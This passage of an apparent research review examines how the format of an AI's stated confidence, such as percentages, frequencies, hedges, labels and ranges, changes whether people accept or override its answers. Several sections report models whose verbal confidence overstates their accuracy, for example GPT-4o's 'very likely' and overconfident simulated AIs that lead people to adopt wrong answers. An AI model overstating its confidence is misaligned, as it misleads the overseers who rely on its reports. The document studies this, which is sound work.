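The frequency sentence in this experiment changed the numbers as well as the wording. For a confidence of q, Cao and colleagues calculated the first count as 100 × q and the second as 100 × q². When q is 72%, those are 72 and about 51. A reader who divides 51 by 72 gets roughly the original percentage, but a reader who doesn't may think the AI is right in 51 cases out of 100, little better than a coin toss.

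The counts describe a program that picks labels at random, calling lesions like this one benign 72% of the time. A classifier that always picks the likelier label would call all 100 of them benign, and about 72 of those labels would be correct.

Squaring also exaggerates differences in confidence. A verdict at 95% gives a second count of about 90, while one at 60% gives 36, so a gap of 35 points becomes 54. That may be why only this group's switching followed the AI's confidence. Testing a plainer sentence, such as "of 100 verdicts like this one, 72 were right", would separate the effect of counting from the effect of squaring. In the road-salting experiments, where the frequency simply restated the percentage, the two formats performed alike.

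Stating the same probability in a different format can still change decisions when the number describes something frightening. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient with a mental disorder. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. Of those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one, only 21% refused.

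Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. "Twenty out of 100" may make clinicians picture 20 violent people, while "20%" remains abstract. If so, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, found that vivid descriptions and frequencies both had this effect, but only on psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

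The answer format also affects how experts judge risk. In a postal survey, 409 of the 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law judged how likely patients were to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They gave lower estimates when the answer scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities. Neither teaching them how to make such judgements nor asking for frequencies instead of probabilities removed this effect. They also gave lower estimates as frequencies than as probabilities, but for the same estimate, they rated a patient as more dangerous if they had expressed it as a frequency.

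These results show that people became more cautious in general, with no sign that they got better at telling cases apart. We can't tell from the case summaries whether detaining 41% or 21% of such patients would be closer to the right policy. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019) presented a hypothetical defendant to 155 former jurors. The format changed how risky he seemed to them but not their decisions about sentencing or release.

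The violence findings don't transfer directly to a machine's confidence in its own answers, because the frequencies counted dangerous patients. Showing people how many of a machine's answers were wrong ("28 of 100 verdicts like this one were wrong") might make them more cautious in the same way, while showing how many were right might reassure them. If so, what is counted could matter more than whether it appears as a percentage or a frequency.

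### A figure or no figure

Larger experiments have compared showing the AI's confidence with not showing it. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people identified plants and animals in 32 photographs. Everyone saw six possible labels ranked by the AI. About half the participants also saw each label's probability and a coloured bar. Those who saw probabilities were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

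The AI's first choice was right on 59% of the images, so people could have gained by choosing it more often, without being better at spotting the AI's errors. When people saw probabilities, their scores moved closer to 59% and varied less from person to person, which fits that explanation. On the animals alone, people who saw probabilities scored 63%, barely above the AI's 62%.

The clearest evidence that displaying confidence helps people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones comes from *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023). In the study, 135 participants each identified objects in 192 distorted photographs with help from one of three classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Half the participants saw only the classifier's first choice. The other half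 saw all 16 possible answers shaded green, with darker shades for higher confidence. All participants learned the right answer after each photograph.

With the best classifier, the shading lowered the odds that people would change their first answer by 30% but raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the worst classifier, it raised the odds of a change by 56% and lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23%. With the middle classifier, people changed their answers more often but were no more or less accurate.

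The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, so Tejeda Lemus and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two, though they suspect that its misleading confidence caused the harm. The shading also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which the plainer display didn't, so some of the effect may have come from those extra suggestions. Still, feedback after every photograph evidently didn't teach people to ignore a misleading display.

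### When the percentage is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only its average stated confidence differed, at 60%, 70% or 80%.

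In the first experiment, which had 126 participants, most of those with a miscalibrated AI didn't notice the problem. After ten practice photographs, they rated the AI as "unconfident", "well-calibrated" or "overconfident". Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

In a second experiment, another 126 people read before the practice round whether their AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated. They also learned the right answer after each practice photograph, and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now identified the problem. The table shows the results for the next 30 photographs, when nobody received feedback.

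| Help during practice | Average stated confidence | Switched to wrong advice | Switched to right advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 17% | 6.5 points |
| None | 70% | 28% | 27% | 11.9 points |
| None | 80% | 41% | 27% | 7.2 points |
| Warning and feedback | 60% | 32% | 20% | 7.0 points |
| Warning and feedback | 70% | 29% | 27% | 12.5 points |
| Warning and feedback | 80% | 32% | 20% | 8.0 points |

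These shares seem to include advice that matched the person's first answer, which would explain why correct advice so rarely led to a switch. The shares can still be compared across groups.

Without help, people gained roughly 12 points from the calibrated AI and about 7 from either of the others. They therefore lost about 40% of the benefit of the advice when the stated confidence was off by an average of 10 points.

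The overconfident AI led people to adopt more of its wrong answers, but no more of its right ones. This is odd, because raising every score should have made both more persuasive. Li and colleagues fixed the average confidence and let individual scores vary by up to 15% around it. If those scores tracked correctness less well in the miscalibrated groups, people would have been less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the inflated average itself.

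Warning people about the overconfident AI reduced how often they adopted its wrong answers, from 41% to 32%. But they also adopted fewer of its right answers, and their gain in accuracy was not significantly different from the gain without a warning. The warning did not detectably help people with the underconfident AI, who had good reason to rely on it more than its scores suggested. Their trust in its predictions fell from about 5.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale.

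The feedback alone probably didn't cause this loss of trust, because people with the calibrated AI received the same kind of feedback and their trust hardly changed. The wording of the warnings may have contributed. The warning about overconfidence gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a 20-point gap that is twice the real one. A reader who took the example literally would have corrected too much. Li and colleagues can't isolate the warning's effect, because they tested it in a separate experiment and always together with feedback. They also showed everyone a percentage, so we can't tell from the results whether a wrong percentage is worse than none.

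Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested a much starker mismatch between confidence and correctness. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. A simulated AI suggested the right answer to ten of them, and Italian phrases described its confidence as high, medium or low. On eight puzzles, the AI had high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven this was reversed, and on the other five its confidence was medium.

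Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the well-matched advice and by only two after the mismatched advice. People were more likely to give up a right answer when wrong advice came with high confidence than with low confidence. Most people who started with a wrong answer kept it when right advice came with low confidence, but switched when it came with high confidence.

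Fregosi and colleagues describe the matched advice as well calibrated, but calibration normally means something weaker. Even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. In this experiment, following the AI at high confidence and rejecting it at low confidence would always have worked on the matched puzzles and never on the others. The experiment therefore shows more about how strongly people follow a label than about how they respond to realistic errors in a probability. Everyone also saw the same advice and label on each puzzle, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

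Exaggerating an AI's confidence can sometimes help people make better decisions. Cao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who adjusted an AI's stated confidence using a model of how people respond to advice. People made more accurate final decisions with the overconfident version than with the calibrated one. This makes sense if they would otherwise have made too little use of good advice. In the city task, the AI was only about five points more accurate than people on their own, so there was less to gain from getting them to accept more of its advice. Exaggeration also makes the AI's wrong answers more convincing.

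### What people bring to the number

Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, may partly explain these mixed results. Participants in the skin-lesion experiment who said they were more familiar with statistics were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Switching helped them on average because the AI was much more accurate than they were, but this doesn't show that they were better at choosing when to switch. People who saw frequencies also didn't feel they understood the AI's confidence better than those who saw percentages.

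Studies of violent offenders offer a better test because they measure whether people assign more security to the higher-risk offender. *Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication* compared four graphs among 442 students. The less numerate students distinguished most between two offenders when they saw a bar graph of the probability. In *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decision Makers*, a study of 60 experienced clinicians, a summary statement of the likelihood of violence also communicated the risk better. A percentage is hard to judge without something to compare it with, and a graph may supply the comparison.

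Numeracy can't make up for a lack of useful knowledge about the case. In the city task, people were right about 65% of the time on their own, close to the AI's 70%. The calibrated AI raised their accuracy by 12 points, to about 77%, which is better than people or the AI did alone. They must have known things that the AI didn't, such as what a particular street looks like. In the plant and animal task, people were right 36% of the time on their own, and with percentages they still did slightly worse than the AI.

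People also have to recognise when their own knowledge is better than the machine's. When the classifier was wrong, the skin-lesion participants often had the right answer and then abandoned it. Their confidence was a poor guide to when they should keep their answer. Of all 15 lesions, they were on average most confident about a benign one that 94% of them wrongly called cancer. Someone whose confidence is this unreliable can fully understand a 72% figure and still not know whether to override the classifier.

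An overseer who can pay for a check needs to know less about their own accuracy, because a calibrated percentage and the costs of the check and of a mistake are enough to decide whether to check. In the skin-lesion, city and puzzle experiments, participants could only keep or change their first answer, so the experiments didn't test whether a percentage helps people decide when to check, which is where it should be most useful.

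## Do words and labels get a different response from numbers?

People usually prefer to express doubt in words, but those who have to act on that doubt usually prefer numbers. Dhami and Mandel (2022) describe this mismatch in their research review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*.

A computer system can show its confidence with a probability word such as "probably", a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", or a label beside its answer such as "Low confidence". The labels are similar to the grades that hospital software gives drug alerts.

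Probability words, two-level labels and hedges differ in how much they convey about the probability. Most readers would at least rank "likely" above "possible". A two-level label shows only whether the system's confidence was above or below a cut-off that the designers chose. A hedge usually has no scale, and an answer without a hedge may seem more certain than it should.

### What a probability word conveys besides a probability

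Readers turn the same word into very different numbers. Dhami and Mandel cite research in which some physicians took "possible" to cover a span of 63 percentage points. Patients tend to read probability words as greater risks than clinicians do. Lay readers of climate reports tend to take words for high probabilities as lower than the writers intended, and words for low probabilities as higher.

Probability words also have a direction. A positive phrase such as "a small chance" draws attention to the possibility that something will happen, and a negative one such as "unlikely" to the possibility that it won't, even when both mean about the same number. This can affect decisions. In one experiment that Dhami and Mandel describe, people were more willing to recommend a medical treatment when its chance of working was described with a positive phrase than with a negative one, even though they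 took the positive phrase to mean a lower probability. In another, people took more precautions against a climate-related event when the wording was positive, and more of those precautions were unnecessary.

Machine confidence could have the same problem. "There is a small chance that this answer is wrong" and "this answer is unlikely to be wrong" could both describe a 10% risk of error. If the effect carries over, people will check the answer more often when they read the first wording. But none of the studies Dhami and Mandel describe on this point involved a machine's answers.

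Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested whether people treat a probability word as advice in two online experiments, with 258 and 601 adults from Canada and the United States. Participants read about a financial adviser who forecast whether a stock would rise substantially. The adviser called the rise "likely" or "unlikely", or gave a percentage with a similar meaning, but never recommended buying or not buying. In the story, the participant invested after a high forecast and didn't invest after a low one, then learned what the stock did.

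When the adviser forecast a high chance that the stock would rise, the format made no difference to the adviser's credibility. When the forecast chance was low but the stock rose, the adviser kept more credibility after giving a percentage than after saying "unlikely". If the stock instead fell, the adviser had more credibility after saying "unlikely".

Collins and Mandel attribute this to the direction of the words. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy. "A 20% chance of rising" mentions a gain without clearly advising for or against buying, so the adviser gets less blame if the stock rises and less credit if it falls. Ratings in the second experiment support this explanation. Participants found "unlikely" clearer as a recommendation than as a statement of probability, and the reverse for a low percentage.

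Participants in the second experiment translated "likely" as 63% on average and "unlikely" as 48%. The second figure is odd because Collins and Mandel had consulted three reviews of earlier research that put "unlikely" near 20%. Some participants may have given the chance that the stock would *not* rise. If so, the average is little evidence of how people understand the word.

Participants also never decided whether to follow the forecast, because the story specified that choice. The experiments therefore measure how much blame or credit an adviser gets, and only suggest what people would do with the next forecast. If a word works like a mild recommendation, it may also lose more influence than a probability does after each false alarm, as Bolton and Katok found with explicit recommendations.

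Dhami and Mandel report in their review that national security officials who received numerical probabilities were more willing to gather further information than officials who received words, and did not make riskier decisions. An overseer deciding whether to check an AI's output faces a similar choice.

### Labels against percentages

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared labels directly with percentages in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. The screenshot had one of six displays:

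| Display | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label below the answer | "High" label | "Low" label |
| Bubble (the same label, made more prominent) | "High" label | "Low" label |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Sources with a sentence | For example, that plant experts agree | For example, that few sources list the same instructions |
| Sources only | No confidence stated | No confidence stated |
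| No indicator | No confidence stated | No confidence stated |

People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

Before the reveal, people trusted the chatbot slightly more with a label than with a percentage (d = 0.13). Here d, which is a different measure from d', is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the label group would give a higher rating than one from the percentage group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. Source icons had a similar advantage over percentages. No other differences in trust between the displays were significant, including comparisons with no indicator.

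Even this small advantage may not come from the format. Each group's average combines people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence, and Warren and colleagues did not establish that readers take "low" to mean 30% or "high" to mean 85%. If readers take "low confidence" to mean something like 50%, the label group will show more trust because the label suggests a more reliable answer than 30% does.

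The confidence level itself also had little effect. Across the four displays that stated a confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of five on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. That gap did not differ detectably between formats, so there is no sign that people responded more strongly to a fall from 85% to 30% than to a change from "high" to "low". A confidence of 30% means the answer is probably wrong, so its small effect is surprising. However, each person saw only one screenshot and had no other confidence figure to compare it with.

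Once people learned whether the answer was right, the display no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Trust then depended mainly on correctness, with a d of 1.94 between right and wrong answers. It fell furthest when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. Collins and Mandel did find that format affected credibility after the outcome, but only for low-probability forecasts, and in opposite directions for right and wrong ones. An overall average would hide such a pattern, so the two results may not conflict. However, Warren and colleagues also tested for combined effects of format, confidence and correctness on the change in trust, and found nothing significant.

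The experiment measured ratings, and nobody had to accept or reject an answer. It also couldn't show whether any display helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because both kinds appeared with high and low confidence. More trust in labels was therefore not an advantage in itself.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, most of whom said they preferred percentages to labels. The interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A precise number is not much use to an overseer who misunderstands what it measures. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these readings are, but a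 line explaining what the number means would be easy to add.

Labels can also be too broad for the decision at hand, though this experiment didn't test that. If "high confidence" covers everything above 85%, the car buyer can't tell which verdicts fall short of the 98% needed to skip an inspection.

### Hedges inside the answer

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured decisions as well as ratings. The researchers asked 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers. The fictional search engine was right on four of the eight questions. Participants could open the links in its answers or search the web themselves.

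One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. A second group saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half the answers. A third saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", also on half. A fourth group never saw the AI's answers. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one. The percentages in the table are estimates from statistical models.

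| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure" on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear" on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The "I'm not sure" group agreed with the AI significantly less often than the group without hedges and answered more questions correctly. Because the AI was right half the time, rejecting more of its answers at random would not have changed accuracy. The nine-point gain therefore suggests that the additional answers people rejected were mostly wrong. The differences for the "It's not clear" group were in the same direction but smaller and not statistically significant.

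A random hedge can't help anyone identify a particular wrong answer, even though this gain looks like better discrimination. Kim and colleagues' separate results for right and wrong answers help explain the gain. The values of d' and c below are calculated from their estimates, and c is again the general reluctance to override.

| Answers | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | d' | c |
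|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 67% accepted, 33% overridden | 12% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "I'm not sure" group, answers without a hedge | 44% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| "I'm not sure" group, answers with a hedge | 52% | 11% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| "It's not clear" group, answers without a hedge | 33% | 5% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| "It's not clear" group, answers with a hedge | 48% | 17% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Group without AI answers (how often they differed from the AI) | 65% | 22% | 1.1 | 0.2 |

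People in the "I'm not sure" group were more willing to override hedged answers than unhedged ones, but no better at telling which of the hedged answers were wrong. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the group that saw no hedges, whether or not the answer was hedged. The occasional hedge may therefore have made people more careful throughout the task.

Differences in web searching partly fit this explanation. People used their own searches for about 93% of answers in the group without AI, compared with 19% in the group that saw AI answers without hedges. Seeing the AI's answers seems to have replaced searching and so lowered discrimination. The figure in the "I'm not sure" group was 27%, which was not significantly different from 19%, although people in that group searched more often when an answer had a hedge (34% against 23%). The split by right and wrong answers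 was exploratory, and the estimates come from separate models, so small differences in d' mean little.

When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, so the first-person wording may not have affected either. People's willingness to use the system did clearly differ, averaging 2.91 out of five after "I'm not sure" and 3.36 after "It's not clear". People who saw "I'm not sure" more often blamed the AI's limitations for its uncertainty (21% against 7%), while those who saw "It's not clear" more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. An overseer who thinks the question is hard may have less reason to distrust the system's other answers.

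The results also depend on the AI being wrong half the time. Suppose it were right on 90% of questions and people overrode right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Adding "It's not clear" to answers at random would cut people's accuracy on those questions from about 89% to 80%, because most of the extra overrides would be of right answers. Even in the actual experiment, neither hedged group did better than the people who never saw the AI's answers.

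### Hedges on the right answers and on the wrong ones

A hedge should be more useful when it appears mostly on errors. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 similar pieces and place it. The person knows the target pattern but can't see the AI's board. The AI, GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece on only 36% of the moves in the study.

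The 210 participants, all UK residents, each read one of five versions of an exchange up to the AI's reply. They could accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. In the table's d' values, every response other than acceptance counts as an override.

| What people saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% | 0.0 |
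| Message with a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 36% | 74% | 1.0 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 50% | 60% | 0.3 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 30% | 65% | 0.9 |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped considerably, because they could compare the piece described with the one they had asked for. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones helped further, and people then told right moves from wrong ones about as well as when they could see the board.

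Those hedges required the researchers to know which moves were wrong, so no real system could place them that way. In the fourth version, hedges appeared wherever the model's own estimates were spread widely across the possible pieces. Of the 42 moves that received a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, only slightly above the 64% error rate for all moves. Acceptance of wrong moves with a hedge was 41%, down from 57% when the same moves had only a description. For right moves, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

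With the model's own hedges, discrimination was clearly worse than with the ideal hedges. It was also lower than with a description alone, but not significantly. People rated the AI as sounding much less confident in both hedged versions, so they noticed the hedges. Poor placement is therefore the more likely reason the model's own hedges didn't help.

These participants judged recorded moves, and their choices didn't affect the game. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a newer one might place its hedges better. Poelitz and colleagues found that the uncertainty of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 only weakly picked out those models' own errors in the same game. They didn't show people hedges from either model.

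In the experiments reported in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether a model's answers were right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

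UC Irvine (2025), summarizing this research, reports that people were least confident in answers when the wording expressed low confidence and most confident when it expressed high confidence. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. A hedge may therefore have less effect in a long answer than in a short one, though this hasn't been shown. The experiments measured people's beliefs about the answers, not their decisions to override them.

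Experiments that record what people do after reading a hedge may give more direct evidence about checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) adapts Kim and colleagues' measures to compare uncertainty shown at different levels of detail, and logs whether people open links or run their own searches.

### When a model's "likely" differs from the reader's

Even when a model puts the right words on the right answers, readers can misjudge its confidence if they attach different probabilities to those words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave close to the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain",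 but they gave most other expressions higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

The average of 37 for "possible" doesn't describe a typical reader, because people's answers cluster near zero and near 50. The gap for "unlikely" may matter more. If the word stands for a higher probability in a model's output than readers assume, they will underestimate the risk of an error labeled "unlikely".

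*When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (Ballon, 2026), a University of Southern California news article, describes an older study by Kejriwal, Tang and Shen that found a similar gap for "likely". People took the word to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths. Models and people differed significantly on 13 of the 17 phrases studied.

Both studies asked models what the words mean. An overseer needs to know how often a model's answers are right when it uses those words, and that may be quite different from the stated meaning. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, estimated this for GPT-4o. They gave each phrase the probability that best predicted which of the model's answers to science questions were right, then compared that probability with the number people attach to the phrase.

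| Phrase | People's reading | Model's figure | What the model's figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 37% | 51% | Average number given by 19 models (Petridis and colleagues) |
| Likely | About 67% | About 80% | Number often given by GPT-4 (Ballon) |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% | Fitted to the correctness of GPT-4o's answers (Duan and colleagues) |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% | Fitted to the correctness of GPT-4o's answers (Duan and colleagues) |

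The two kinds of figure are compatible, because a model can translate "very likely" as 85% when asked and still be right far less than 85% of the time when it uses the phrase. Someone who took GPT-4o's "very likely" at face value would then accept too many wrong answers.

The exact fitted values may be unreliable. The same method gave "likely" a probability of zero, which would mean that GPT-4o's "likely" answers were almost always wrong. This suggests that some phrases appeared too rarely for a reliable estimate. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also several generations old, so these figures shouldn't be used to interpret current models.

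Kejriwal suggests that systems could show a numerical range beside a word like "likely". Research on human communication suggests that this would help only partly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns a numerical range to each of its probability words. Dhami and Mandel report that readers' interpretations matched the intended range 28% of the time when they saw the words alone and 54% of the time when the range appeared in brackets beside the word, so many readers evidently kept their own interpretation.

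The order of words and numbers can matter too. Forecasters who wrote "unlikely, 20%" lost more credibility after an error than those who put the number first. A system that uses both might do better to start with the number, if the number is calibrated.

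## Do ranges and lists of possible answers change acceptance?

A machine can show its confidence through the answer itself, instead of adding a percentage or a word to it. When its confidence is lower, it can give a wider range for a quantity, such as a car's value, or a longer list of possible answers for a category, such as the car's condition.

A range makes acceptance harder to define. A buyer who values a car at €11,500 hasn't contradicted an app that puts it between €11,000 and €13,500. The clearest evidence on acceptance therefore comes from experiments that show people the same best guess with or without a range, so that everyone has a single answer to accept or reject.

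### A best guess with a range around it

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people in the United States. In ten of them, participants predicted points or hits in upcoming basketball, baseball or football games. In the other two, they predicted deaths from COVID-19 or how 100 people had answered survey questions. Participants made their own prediction and then saw one from a statistical model or, in two experiments, a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the experiments, participants then chose which of the two predictions, their own or the advice, to submit for a cash bonus.

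People chose the advice about three percentage points more often when it came with a range. Adding a range increased acceptance in 11 of the 12 experiments, and the increase was statistically significant in seven. The table shows how often people followed the advice without and with a range in three of the experiments.

| Experiment | Everyone | Own prediction inside the range | Own prediction outside the range |
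|---|---|---|---|
| Football points, good advice | 30% → 33% | 24% → 27% | 56% → 61% |
| Baseball hits, random advice | 31% → 35% | 26% → 28% | 46% → 59% |
| Survey answers, 95% range | 35% → 41% | 32% → 28% | 36% → 46% |

Most of the gain usually came from people whose own prediction lay outside the range. People whose prediction lay inside it sometimes gave the advice less weight when they saw the range. In the COVID-19 experiment, their average weight of advice fell from 0.43 to 0.37. People seem to use a range to check their own prediction, giving it up more readily if it falls outside and sometimes holding on to it if it falls inside.

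That test is only as reliable as the range. In the baseball experiment in the table, the adviser's guesses were random and people's own predictions were closer to the truth on average, yet more of them switched when given a range. In another baseball experiment, some participants received good advice and others received randomised advice. Those given good advice followed it about eight percentage points more often, but adding a range had much the same effect on both groups. The ranges made people more willing to accept advice in general, with no sign that they became better at telling good advice from bad.

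One reason may be that a range makes the adviser seem more accurate. In the survey experiment, people rated the advice 5.4 out of 9 for accuracy without a range and about 5.7 with one, although the best guesses were the same.

In each sports experiment, these ranges had the same width for every game, so they could hardly have helped anyone spot the weaker forecasts. The survey experiment compared 75% and 95% ranges, and people followed the advice equally often with either. But the 95% range was wider because it had to contain the answer more often, not because the advice was less certain. The experiments therefore don't show how people respond when a machine gives wider ranges for less certain answers.

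### Ranges for the temperature

Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, found some evidence that ranges can improve judgement. In three experiments, people used weather forecasts that gave a single temperature, either alone or with the range expected to contain the actual temperature. Those who saw a range were better at identifying unreliable forecasts and more decisive about precautions.

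*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, a later review by the same researchers (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021), reports that the ranges also led to better decisions about issuing freeze warnings. Each range had an 80% chance of containing the temperature, and people could see whether the temperature that mattered for the warning fell inside or outside it. People seem to have applied the same kind of test to their own predictions in the sports experiments, but for freeze warnings the number they tested was relevant to the decision.

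People who saw a range also expected a narrower spread of temperatures than people who saw a single number. People know forecasts can be wrong, and they apparently imagine larger errors when they aren't given a range. This could help explain why ranges made advice more persuasive to Gaertig and Simmons's participants, though neither team tested this.

The way a range is displayed can change how people interpret it. When Joslyn and Savelli drew a temperature range as a bracket, 36% of people took the upper end for the daytime high and the lower end for the night-time low, despite a prominent key. These people thought the bracket showed how the temperature would change over the day, with no uncertainty. Broken lines, blurred ends and a more prominent key did not help. When the researchers replaced the drawing with text, 94% of people identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

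### Does it matter why the machine is unsure?

A machine may give a wide range because the outcome is hard for anyone to predict (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the machine has seen few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty). The difference should matter to an overseer. If house prices in an area vary for no visible reason, the overseer's estimate will probably be no better than the machine's. But an overseer who knows the area may well do better if the machine has little data on similar houses.

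In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested whether the source of an AI's uncertainty changes how people respond to it. In the first of two experiments, 80 Americans estimated the prices of 12 houses from four facts about each, such as living space and number of bedrooms. They then saw a simulated AI's price range and could revise their estimate. The ranges ran from 3% either side of the midpoint to 90% either side, which for a midpoint of $500,000 would be $50,000 to $950,000. Half the participants learned beforehand that the uncertainty came from variability in prices, and half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge.

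The AI gave no best guess, so Holstein and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the midpoint of the range. A weight of 1 means moving all the way. The values below are calculated from their statistical model, treating its measure of uncertainty as a proportion.

| First estimate | Stated source of uncertainty | Weight at ±10% | Weight at ±90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the range | Variable prices | 0.84 | 0.57 |
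| Outside the range | Gaps in the AI's knowledge | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Inside the range | Variable prices | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Inside the range | Gaps in the AI's knowledge | 0.29 | 0.24 |

People whose first estimate lay outside the range relied on the midpoint less as the range widened. This was sensible, because the simulation placed the midpoint further from the true price when the range was wider. At ±40%, for example, the midpoint was off by about 30%. People whose first estimate was inside the range moved much less, whatever its width.

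The stated source of the uncertainty made no significant difference. Reliance fell somewhat faster when the uncertainty came from gaps in the AI's knowledge, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.08). Holstein and colleagues present it as a finding in their conclusion, but their test doesn't support it.

In the second experiment, another 80 people each priced 16 homes. Some saw only the range, while others also saw separate ratings, from "very low" to "very high", for the two sources of uncertainty. The average weight people gave the advice was 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings, not a significant difference. Among people who saw the ratings, the weight fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, where at least half of the responses gave the advice no weight. At any rating, the source of the uncertainty again made no detectable difference.

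In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the ratings were more likely to reject the advice outright when uncertainty from either source was high. The researchers did not analyse whether people relied on the advice appropriately or whether their estimates improved, so we don't know if those rejections were wise.

The task also gave people little reason to treat the two sources differently, because someone who knows four facts about a house can't fill the gaps in an AI's data. A local estate agent might respond differently to "few similar houses in the data", so the result isn't evidence that experts would ignore the source.

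### How a program builds a list

Designers have to choose how long to make a list, just as they have to choose how wide to make a range. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the length so that the list contains the right answer at a rate set in advance. It works with any program that gives each possible label a score, such as a probability.

Suppose an app uses photographs to rate a car's condition as excellent, good, fair or poor. It gives a list of possible ratings, and its designers want the list to include the right one 80% of the time.

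First, they take cars that the app didn't learn from and whose true condition they know. Real systems would use hundreds or thousands, but nine are enough to show the arithmetic. For each car they calculate

score = 1 − probability the app gave to the right label

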